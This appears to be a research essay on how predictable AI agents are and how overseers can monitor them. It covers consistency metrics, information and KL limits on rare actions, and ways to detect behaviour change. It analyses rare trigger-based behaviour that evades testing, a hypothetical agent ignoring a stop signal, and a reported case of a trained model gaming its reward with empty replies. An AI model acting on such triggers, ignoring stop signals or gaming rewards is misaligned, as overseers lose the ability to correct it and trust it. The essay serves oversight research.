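An overseer may care more about whether an agent succeeds than about how. The metric (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, measures how consistent the outcomes are. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four out of five succeed. The agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent usually succeeds. The least accurate agent succeeds on 17% of tasks and scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently.

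Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models are much better calibrated than earlier ones, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they are not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Given a random success and a random failure, the chance that the agent was more confident about the success ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents, where guessing would give 0.5. An overseer who relies on an agent's own confidence can therefore estimate how many tasks failed much better than they can identify which ones.

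When the agents received the same instructions in different words, they kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, so frequencies counted under one wording may not hold under another.

### Why the same task turns out differently

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of variation between runs in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. One strong agent, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly 42% of the tasks.

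They changed one thing at a time and counted how often a single run succeeded and how often all three runs of a task did:

| Agent | Change | One run succeeds | All three runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No randomness in sampling | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | No randomness in sampling | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| UI-TARS | No randomness in sampling | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
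| GPT-5 | Cosmetic changes to the screen | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cosmetic changes to the screen | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Cosmetic changes to the screen | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% |
| GPT-5 | Clearer instructions | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clearer instructions | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Clearer instructions | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

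If the three runs always agreed, the last two columns would be equal. Setting the temperature to zero and using software that avoids the rounding problem removes sampling randomness, but the columns remain 8 to 13 percentage points apart. With these settings, the model gives the same output for the same input, so the remaining differences presumably start outside it, for instance in what the screen showed at a particular moment. Making the agent follow one fixed plan in every run did not close the gap either.

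Cosmetic changes to the screen made a clear difference only for Claude. Clearer instructions helped all three of the stronger agents. An ambiguous instruction allows several reasonable plans, and the automatic check may accept only some of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions using the code that checks the answers, so a real user could seldom be as precise. Much of the benefit came from agents succeeding more often in general. For Kimi, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding three times grew slightly.

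Feedback during the task helped more. When a simulated user explained what was wrong with a failed attempt and let the agent retry up to five times, the share of tasks that Kimi solved in all three runs rose from 35.7% to 63.4%. With retries but no explanation, the share reached 49.6%. Starting from the clearer instructions, extracting a plan and refining it over two rounds raised GPT-5's share from 57.6% to 65.1% but did not raise Claude's.

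These results are fairly encouraging for an overseer. If Claude had the same independent 70% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only about 35% of tasks. It did so on 61%, so the outcome depends heavily on the task, and an overseer can learn which tasks Claude completes reliably. Some of the remaining variation comes from the instructions and the screen, which an overseer can record or control. If we count only the instruction as the state, H(A|S) includes all of that variation and makes the agent look more random than it is.

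### Random errors and systematic errors

An overseer who knows that an agent will make mistakes also wants to know whether it will repeat the same ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by collecting at least 30 answers to each question in most of their experiments and splitting the average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

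Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of two-option questions right. The first always gets the same 10% wrong, while the second has a 10% chance of a mistake on every question. With squared error, the error-incoherence is 0 for the first model and 0.9 for the second. They differ in the same way as the two clerks who each returned 10% of forms. After one trial run, an overseer could list all the mistakes the first model will make, but would learn almost nothing about which questions the second will get wrong next. However, a majority vote over several answers would remove most of the random mistakes but none of the consistent ones.

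Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about an AI's attitude to things like being switched off. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the split based on KL divergence. Squared error gave similar patterns.

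Their most robust finding is that errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than those with less, although the two groups were similarly accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model but Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the effect of a model happening to reason for longer.

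Averaging several answers from o4-mini also matched theory, reducing the variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaving the bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, since it may be unable to undo the first one and try again.

The findings on model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were at least as random, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so the errors that remained were more random.

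Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Critics objected to the definition of incoherence behind this conclusion. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how many errors the model makes. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, yet 99.9% of its error is random. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. The ratio also doesn't show whether an agent pursues a consistent goal, which is what "coherence" usually means in discussions of AI risk.

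The clerk illustrates the problem. The clerk's goal never changes, and the clerk always follows the best policy for the available capacity. With squared error, the figures are:

| Capacity (bits) | Forms handled wrongly | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 0.93 |

As the clerk becomes more capable, the clerk makes fewer errors and a larger share of them is random, but the clerk's goal stays the same. So a high score doesn't rule out a constant goal, including one the overseer would dislike.

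Critics also objected that the link between length and incoherence is nearly automatic. They argued that harder tasks cause more slips but no more deliberate misbehaviour, so the random share of errors has to rise. The comparison of longer and shorter answers to the same question partly answers this objection. Another complaint was that the paper emphasised the experiments in which larger models were more incoherent and passed over those in which they were not.

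Hägele and colleagues replied that they had meant to study what errors are like, which is a separate question from how often they occur. They accepted that "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their wording was too strong. Their revised blog post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". They kept their main conclusion. They think an AI that deliberately pursued the wrong goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

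That is true only if the tests include the situations in which it does so. An AI that behaves differently in one rare state adds nothing to bias or variance until that state occurs. Hägele and colleagues point out that none of their tasks had a meaningfully misspecified reward. When the reward is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

### Training agents to be predictable

Developers could also train agents to be predictable. *Robust Predictable Control*, the 2021 paper on agents that use few bits, does this by penalising information. The agent forecasts what it will observe next and is penalised for each bit by which its encoding of the actual observation departs from the forecast. It can reduce the penalty by seeking out predictable situations and by forecasting better. For a given number of bits, these agents earned up to five times as much reward as agents with a standard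 information penalty, and they coped better with disturbances. The gain is only over other compressed agents, because a tighter limit on information can never raise the best reward available in the original task.

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalise unpredictability itself. Their method, PARL, maximises

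expected reward − k × entropy rate

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the agent's next state for an observer who knows its path so far. It can be very different from the uncertainty in overall frequencies. A robot that shuttles between two rooms spends half its time in each, so its location has an entropy of 1 bit, but its entropy rate is zero because its next move is certain.

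The entropy rate depends on the policy, which makes it awkward to use as a reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace it during training with a simpler quantity, the uncertainty about the next state once the current state and the action are known:

s(x,u) = −Σ P(y|x,u) log P(y|x,u)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor that always leads to the lift, or a crowded lobby where it is equally likely to have to pass the crowd on the left or the right. The robot's next state is certain if it takes the corridor, while the lobby adds 1 bit of uncertainty. If the lobby gives 0.3 more reward, the robot prefers the corridor whenever the penalty on uncertainty exceeds 0.3 per bit.

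This substitute ignores any randomness in the agent's own choices. If each action has only one possible result, the substitute is zero for every policy, even one that picks actions by coin toss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy minimises both the substitute and the true entropy rate. So the method can lead to a fully predictable agent, but the penalty mainly steers the agent away from unpredictable surroundings. They report that agents trained this way on robotics and driving tasks were much more predictable and earned near-optimal rewards.

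An information penalty, like a capacity limit, does not restrict H(A|S), the randomness of the agent's actions in a given state. The entropy rate, however, includes that randomness wherever different actions lead to different states.

Later work gives some idea of the drawbacks. For example, the learners that Wu and Sims trained earned less reward under a heavier information penalty. Rabanser and colleagues found that language-model agents have improved noticeably in calibration and safety but only a little in consistency. They suspect that developers may not yet be training for consistency, and they recommend measuring it so that developers can train for it.

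An agent with a very low entropy rate can still surprise its overseer, because the entropy rate is an average. If one step in a million differs from the usual, that adds only about 0.00002 bits per step, which would barely change a penalty of this kind.

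## How an information limit treats rare actions

An uncommon action can be a rare draw or a response to a rare state, as with the two clerks who each returned 10% of forms. The same is true of much rarer actions. Suppose two other clerks each shred one form in a million. One picks forms at random, while the other shreds exactly the forms with a red stamp.

An action can be rare because the policy seldom draws it or because the state that leads to it is rare. Only the first kind requires randomness in the policy, since a deterministic policy still takes rare actions in rare states. An information limit affects the two kinds differently, but in both cases the effect depends on the agent's gain or loss, not the overseer's.

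### Rare draws

When an agent takes two actions equally often overall, P(a) cancels out of the odds formula and leaves

π(worse action|s) / π(better action|s) = exp(−βΔ)

where Δ is how much less the worse action is worth to the agent in that state. Suppose a clerk should archive half of all papers and shred the other half, and either mistake costs the clerk 2. With β = 5, the clerk makes a mistake with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, which is 4.5 in 100,000, or about 45 mistakes in a million decisions. If a mistake costs 1, the rate is 0.67%. If it costs 3, the rate is about 3 in 10 million.

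At 45 mistakes in a million, the limit barely constrains the clerk. The policy's complexity is 0.9993 bits, and perfect sorting would take exactly 1 bit.

Only the clerk's own losses appear in the formula. Suppose some of the papers are personnel files, and the clerk loses only 0.1 for misfiling one. At the same β, the clerk shreds 38% of the personnel files that belong in the archive. Each shredded file might expose the office to a ruinous lawsuit, but the error rate stays the same unless the clerk shares that loss. To bring the rate below one in a million, the office would have to raise the clerk's loss to at least 13.8/β, or 2.76. This assumes that β stays fixed. If the amount of information is capped instead, raising the clerk's loss on personnel files takes capacity away from other papers.

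The suppression also applies to each wrong action separately. Suppose a clerk files papers in 1,001 drawers, each of them right for an equal share of the papers, so that every paper has 1,000 wrong drawers. If choosing a wrong drawer lowers the clerk's reward by 2, the clerk picks any particular wrong drawer about 43 times in a million, but 4.3% of papers end up in some wrong drawer. An overseer can therefore be less worried about one specific mistake than about mistakes in general.

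The factor P(a) further reduces the probability of actions that the agent rarely takes in any situation. If the clerk shreds only one paper in 1,000, and wrongly shredding a paper carries a loss of 2, the rate of wrongful shredding falls from 45 in a million to roughly 45 in a billion.

Matějka and McKay point out that an optimal agent never selects an action that is worse than one particular alternative in every state. If archiving papers is always better for the clerk than burning them, the clerk never burns them, but does shred some by mistake because shredding is right for other papers. In this model, a rare draw can cause a disaster only through an action that the agent has good reason to take in some other state, so an overseer can begin a list of possible accidents with such actions.

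That result fails if the agent is also penalized for departing from a fixed baseline, because every option in the baseline then keeps some probability. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, notes that such an agent can end up, without deliberately choosing it, with an outcome that is worse than another in every state.

### What a special response costs

The clerk who looks for red stamps responds in a special way to a rare state, which occurs once in a million forms. In that state, the clerk's behaviour departs from habit by log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, which is 100 times the 0.2-bit capacity of the clerk in the earlier examples. But policy complexity is an average over states, so this departure adds only about 0.00002 bits per form.

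With a capacity of 0.2 bits, an agent could have more than 9,000 different responses of this kind, each reserved for its own one-in-a-million state, if it used the capacity for nothing else. So an overseer who knows only that an agent's policy is simple on average can't rule out special behaviour in rare states. This follows from the definition of mutual information and holds whether or not the agent is optimal.

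The agent can also affect how rare a state is. Arumugam and colleagues note that some versions of the model fix the frequency of each state in advance, while others use the frequencies that the agent's own policy produces. An agent that can look for red stamps, or add them, may make a rare state common. The same response then uses more capacity and occurs much more often than the overseer expected.

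### When the agent keeps a special response

A tiny cost in bits doesn't mean that the agent will pay it, since the benefit is also tiny on average. The condition for unused actions gives the break-even point. Suppose the agent always does the usual thing. A special response would gain it g in a rare state with probability p and lose it d in every other state. The agent leaves the response unused as long as

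(1 − p)·exp(−βd) + p·exp(βg) ≤ 1

If the response would be a costly mistake elsewhere, the first term is close to zero, and the agent adopts the response only when

g > ln(1/p)/β

For a one-in-a-million state, that is 13.8/β. The logarithm makes the threshold rise slowly as the state gets rarer:

| How often the state occurs | Added complexity (bits per decision) | Gain needed | Gain needed at β = 5 |
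|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 6.9/β | 1.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 13.8/β | 2.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000003 | 20.7/β | 4.1 |

Making a state a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, raises the required gain by only 50%. The average gain and the average information used both shrink in proportion to how often the state occurs, so that factor cancels out. Rarity then affects the required gain only through the number of bits needed to single out the state when it occurs.

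Once the gain passes the threshold, the agent quickly comes to rely on the response. If the response is a costly mistake elsewhere, solving the two-action problem gives

π(special response|rare state) ≈ 1 − exp(−β(g − g*))

where g* is the threshold. At β = 5 and a probability of one in a million, the agent never uses a response that gains it 2.7. It uses one that gains 2.9 about half the time, one that gains 3.2 about 90% of the time, and one that gains 4 about 99.8% of the time.

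Compression therefore removes special responses to rare states where little is at stake for the agent, but keeps those where the agent has much to gain. If one form in a million uses an outdated layout, and handling it differently would gain the clerk 0.5, the best policy treats it like any other form. An overseer of such an agent has fewer pointless quirks to worry about. But if one form in a million has a banknote inside, and pocketing it is worth 4 to the clerk, the clerk almost always pockets it.

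The limit can also remove responses that the overseer needs. Suppose the supervisor rings a bell to stop work once in a million forms, and obeying is worth 1 to the clerk. The clerk wants to obey, but listening for the bell isn't worth the information it takes, so under the best policy at β = 5 the clerk ignores it. I find this the more worrying half of the result, because testing the clerk on ordinary forms wouldn't reveal the problem.

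All these thresholds assume that information is scarce. If the agent has more capacity than its ordinary work requires, it can use extra information without doing that work any worse, so β is unbounded and the agent keeps every special response that gains it anything. The thresholds also assume that the agent already knows how much the response would gain it, which is a strong assumption about a state it may never have encountered.

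### Rare responses that depend on other options

An agent rarely has just one usual action. Armenter, Müller-Itten and Stangebye (2020), in *Rational Inattention via Ignorance Equivalence*, handle the general case by replacing all the agent's current options with one fictitious action, the ignorance equivalent. The agent would be equally well off choosing freely from its real options or committing blindly to the fictitious one, and adding the fictitious action to the real options would not help. In our notation, the fictitious action's payoff in state s is ln Z(s)/β.

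A new action enters the optimal policy if and only if it would be worth using when the only other available action is the ignorance equivalent. The overseer can therefore apply the threshold to a complicated agent by measuring the gain g against ln Z(s)/β instead of against a single usual action. If the agent already handles the rare state fairly well, the gain is smaller and the special response is less likely to be worthwhile.

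Whether a special response is worthwhile can change when the agent gets new options. Armenter and colleagues show that some unused actions would remain unused whatever else became available, while others would come into use if the right action were added. An overseer who has calculated that a special response isn't worthwhile should therefore repeat the calculation after giving the agent a new tool, even if the tool seems unrelated to that response.

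The calculation also has to be very accurate. Each step of the Blahut-Arimoto iteration multiplies each action's frequency by a factor. If we stop when the largest factor is 1 + ε, a result from Armenter and colleagues implies that the actions with factors of ½ or less have a combined frequency of at most about 2ε in the exact solution. With ε = 0.001, we can say only that those actions make up less than 0.2% of decisions. To show that they make up less than one in a million, we need an ε of about half a millionth.

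### Which results depend on the Shannon cost

The number of bits that a special response adds to policy complexity follows from the definition of policy complexity. The exponential suppression of rare draws and the threshold of ln(1/p)/β are proved only for an agent that is optimal under a Shannon penalty. Under other penalties, the probability of a rare draw can fall more slowly or reach zero, as the Tsallis examples showed.

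Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, identify the axiom that distinguishes the Shannon model, "Invariance under Compression". Roughly, if every action has the same payoff in two states, merging the states into one doesn't change the agent's behaviour, regardless of how the states look.

This is a strong assumption for rare states. Under the Shannon cost, noticing a fire alarm takes as much information as noticing a misplaced comma, if the two are equally rare. But Dean and Neligh's experiment with coloured balls showed that people find similar states harder to tell apart. An agent with that kind of cost might respond to a conspicuous rare signal for a gain well below 13.8/β, and miss an inconspicuous one even when the gain is well above that. An overseer who wants the agent to obey a stop signal should therefore make the signal conspicuous. By the same reasoning,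 anyone who wanted to set off bad behaviour would choose a conspicuous trigger.

Caplin and colleagues also develop more general models that allow for a weak response to incentives, like the one Dean and Neligh observed.

### Rare events under a KL limit

Developers who fine-tune a language model often penalise or cap its KL divergence from a reference policy. If the cap applies in each state separately, staying close to the reference policy in common states doesn't let the model diverge more in a rare one, so we might expect the cap to keep rare events rare.

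Suppose the reference policy gives an event probability p₀ in some state, and the new policy gives it probability p. The event could be one action or any set of actions, such as all the answers that reveal a password. How large can p be if the divergence in that state is at most C bits?

First, we reduce the problem to two outcomes, "event" and "no event". Merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) takes the same step to study how far training shifts a model towards correct answers in mathematics. It follows that

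C ≥ p·log₂(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)]

Next, we separate the terms that contain p₀ from those that don't:

C ≥ p·log₂(1/p₀) + (1 − p)·log₂[1/(1 − p₀)] − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it, and H(p) is at most 1 bit. That leaves

p ≤ (C + 1)/log₂(1/p₀)

For an event with an original probability of one in a billion, log₂(1/p₀) is about 30. With 1 bit of divergence, the event's probability can't exceed 2/30, or about 7%. Solving the two-outcome inequality exactly gives a maximum of about 4%. A policy reaches that maximum by making the event more likely and scaling down everything else in proportion. The exact limits for other cases are:

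| Original probability | 0.1 bits | 1 bit | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.9% | 6.8% | 55% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5% | 4.2% | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.3% | 3.0% | 27% |

An information limit of one bit still allows a one-in-a-billion event to become about 40 million times as likely. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that, for a fixed KL budget, the highest probability a rare action can reach shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/p₀), where p₀ is its original probability. Making the action rarer to begin with therefore does little to limit how likely it can become.

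This bound holds for any two policies, without assuming a Shannon cost or an optimal agent, but it gives only the highest possible probability. With the usual penalty of λ per nat, the best policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 4% only if the event is worth about 17.6λ more to the agent than the alternatives. As before, the event becomes common only if it benefits the agent enough, regardless of how much the overseer loses.

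A KL limit guarantees that events impossible under the reference policy stay impossible. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reference policy never succeeds at a task, no policy at a finite divergence from it can succeed either. This guarantee is of limited use for language models because a softmax at a positive temperature gives every token some probability.

If the limit applies only to the average over states, it puts almost no bound on actions in rare states. An average of 1 bit allows a divergence of up to a million bits in a one-in-a-million state, which is enough to make nearly any possible action certain.

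### Long sequences and new situations

The same arithmetic applies to a whole conversation, where the divergence adds up over every token. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. They capped the divergence from the original model, Mixtral, at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. A cap of 20 nats allows the trained model to make an event certain even if it had a one-in-485-million chance under Mixtral.

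With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then also said nothing, which the reward model scored as neutral, and that score was high enough to make the behavior worth repeating. Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty replies, more of them became likely under the original model too, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. When the conversation was longer but the total budget was unchanged, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence, since the average per token can look small.

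They also doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) would contain a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If so, the trained model was within 10 nats of the model that imitates people but further than that from the people themselves. An imitator has to give some probability to simple behaviour it has never seen, because its data can't rule out that people would do it. Training can then increase that probability.

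The paper's main theorem extends this to rare states, for an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data and more weight to shorter ones. When a simple event happens for the first time, the imitator has no data on what people do next. Some policy can then get close to the highest possible reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on, among other things, the length of the program needed to describe the event and the reward. This divergence does not depend directly on how much human behaviour is in the imitator's data. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and that number falls extremely slowly.

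No one can build this imitator, so the theorem is at most a guide to real systems. The experiment supports part of the argument, that training can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, even under a tight information limit. It did not test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, this imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. They don't yet have a practical way to compute it.

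### When the rewards have heavy tails

In the bound above, a small KL budget still keeps p small. But a rare event can matter a lot if its reward or the damage it does is enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a reward equal to what the developers want plus an error.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Take a reference policy whose reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. A reward above 1,000 is then a one-in-a-billion event. Now raise the chance of exceeding t to 10/t and scale down the rest:

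| Threshold t | Original chance | New chance | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000006 |

Each row adds at least about 10 to the average reward, yet the divergence shrinks towards zero. The divergence is roughly the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t. For a bell-shaped distribution it grows like t², so the divergence rises with t.

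Kwa and colleagues prove the general version: for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as small as we like. They extend this to language models, using the fact that a model writes its answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error in the reward has a heavy tail and the quality developers want has a light tail, the measured reward can go to infinity while quality ends up no better than under the original model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

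The theorem also applies to variables other than reward, such as the overseer's losses. If those losses have a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies that barely diverge from it have an arbitrarily high average loss, so no KL limit above zero can guarantee a bound on expected harm.

But the theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence than find a policy with almost no divergence. A bounded reward rules out the problem, but they warn that clipping a reward can cause other problems. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses. They also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of quality, and quality has a light tail but no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes quality rise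 without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

In tests of two open reward models, the scores were mostly consistent with light tails rather than heavy ones. A search was also made for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. The best text found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out others that would raise the average reward more for the same number of nats. A future reward based on something like financial returns could also well have a heavy tail.

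Later work shows that a limit on mutual information has the same weakness. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that picks one of n options with independent heavy-tailed values. It picks the best option with probability proportional to 1/log n and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the information its choice carries about the values stays bounded, but its average reward can grow without limit. In our terms, this agent has modest policy complexity and gets most of its reward from occasional, extremely well-informed choices.

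Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is

D₂(p‖q) = log₂ Σ p(x)²/q(x)

Under a 1-bit limit on this measure, the probability of an event can rise from one in a billion to only about 3 in 100,000, compared with 4% under KL. At infinite order, a 1-bit limit prevents any event from more than doubling in probability. Similarly, a model that draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward can't make any event more than n times as likely.

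Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit bounds the gain in average reward when tails fall like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails. Their theorem doesn't apply to the 1/t³ example, but a standard inequality covers it because that distribution has a finite variance. With 1 bit of order-2 divergence, the average reward can rise from 1.5 to at most about 2.4. Their experiments mostly had to add heavy tails artificially, because common reward models don't seem to have them. In these experiments, Rényi limits reduced extreme rewards and kept the learned reward closer to the intended one than KL limits did.

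The stricter limit also applies to rare actions the overseer would welcome. If the original model finds the right proof once in a billion attempts, training under a 1-bit limit of order 2 can't raise that rate above about 3 in 100,000.

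## What an overseer can do with a known action distribution

If a limited agent's actions follow stable frequencies, perhaps an overseer doesn't need to predict them one by one. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent with limited capacity has a regular action distribution.
2. An overseer can learn that distribution.
3. Knowing the distribution is enough for oversight.

The first premise is reasonable as long as the agent, its tasks and its rewards stay much the same. The other two both hold for common, correctable mistakes, but they are hard to satisfy together for a rare, irreversible action.

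### The case for relying on frequencies

People already oversee one another this way. A bank knows roughly how much it will lose to miscounting in a year and sets that money aside, even though it doesn't know which cashier will miscount which bundle of notes. It would be odd to demand more predictability from an AI agent than from a cashier. An overseer can easily run an AI agent thousands of times and count its actions without access to its internal workings.

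Even the strictest safety targets are frequencies. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Engineers don't have to predict which flight would fail. An overseer who knew that an agent's chance of causing a disaster was this low could reasonably leave the agent alone.

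### Budgeting for errors

The clerk with a capacity of 0.2 bits gets 4.6% of forms wrong. If each mistake costs $10 to fix, the office can expect about 4,600 mistakes over 100,000 forms, costing $46,000 with a standard deviation of about $660. If it sets aside $47,500, it has about a 99% chance of having enough. It doesn't matter which forms go wrong, because the losses add up. The main danger is correlation between decisions. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair would raise the standard deviation to about $21,000.

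Now suppose that an agent sorting the office's records has a one-in-a-million chance, at each decision, of wiping the only copy of the archive, after which the office has to close. If p is the chance per decision and decisions are independent, the chance of at least one wipe in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Decisions | Chance that the archive is gone |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
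| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

Over a million decisions, the office has a 37% chance of losing nothing and a 63% chance of losing everything. It can't plan around the average of one wipe, which comes from multiplying p by n, because no decisions follow the first wipe to make up for the loss.

An insurer covering 1,000 such offices could budget for the wipes, since about 632 offices would close within their first million decisions. But this works only if the wipes are independent. If every office runs a copy of the same AI, one unusual message might trigger wipes at all of them in the same week. An insurer also can't spread a loss that falls on everyone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that ordinary risk assessment, which combines probability with severity, breaks down if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, because the severity is in effect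 infinite. It suggests the British rule of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer can follow that rule without finding out how large the remaining risk is.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would otherwise get a good average.

### Noticing that behaviour has changed

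Suppose an overseer knows the agent's old action probabilities, p(a), and suspects that they have changed to q(a). After each action, the overseer multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by q(a)/p(a). If nothing has changed, the expected score stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the probabilities have changed to q, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of D(q‖p) nats per decision. The overseer therefore notices the change after roughly

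ln(1/α) / D(q‖p)

decisions. With α = 0.001, so that a false alarm has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance, the results are:

| Change in an action's frequency | Decisions needed | Times the action occurs meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 340 | about 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 490 | about 5 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 490,000 | about 5 |

These figures are optimistic, because an overseer who doesn't know in advance what the change will look like or when it will happen needs longer.

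The last column matters more than the number of decisions, because the overseer has to let a rare action happen about five times to notice a tenfold increase in it. That is acceptable when the action is misfiling a letter, but it makes the check useless when the action is wiping an archive.

An overseer can sometimes get an earlier warning from a more common action. If the clerk's capacity fell from 0.2 to 0.1 bits, the overall error rate would rise from 4.6% to 7.1%, and a supervisor who checked every decision would notice after about 1,100 forms. Taking the clerk off dangerous work at that point might prevent a rarer mistake with the same cause. But this doesn't help when an agent acquires a special response to a rare state, because its everyday behaviour can stay the same.

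The overseer's choice of what to record also makes a large difference. If the office replaces a clerk who returns exactly the faulty forms with one who returns a random tenth, a tally of returns will never show the change. A supervisor who also inspects the forms will catch the first mistake after five or six forms on average, since the new clerk is wrong 18% of the time. A tally can also cause a false alarm if more faulty forms start to arrive while the clerk stays the same.

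### Explaining one action

Suppose a clerk shreds a document that the office needed, and the supervisor wants to know why. Knowing that the clerk shreds one document in a million doesn't help, because the clerk could be shredding at random at that rate or responding to a red stamp.

The document itself may help. Suppose it has a red stamp, and only one document in a million does. A clerk who shreds at random had a one-in-a-million chance of picking such a document, so the stamp is overwhelming evidence for the red-stamp explanation if the supervisor already suspected red stamps. It is much weaker evidence if the supervisor noticed the stamp only afterwards, because every document has so many unusual details that someone looking for a pattern will always find a one-in-a-million detail.

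An overseer of an AI agent can rerun the same case on a copy of the agent that has no real shredder. A random clerk would almost never shred the same document twice, so if the copy also tries to shred it, the cause is almost certainly something in the case. If the copy never tries to in several runs, the original shredding was probably either a rare draw or a response to something that nobody recorded, such as what a web page showed at that moment. This test requires complete records. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks keep an unalterable log of every tool an agent uses and the evidence behind each decision.

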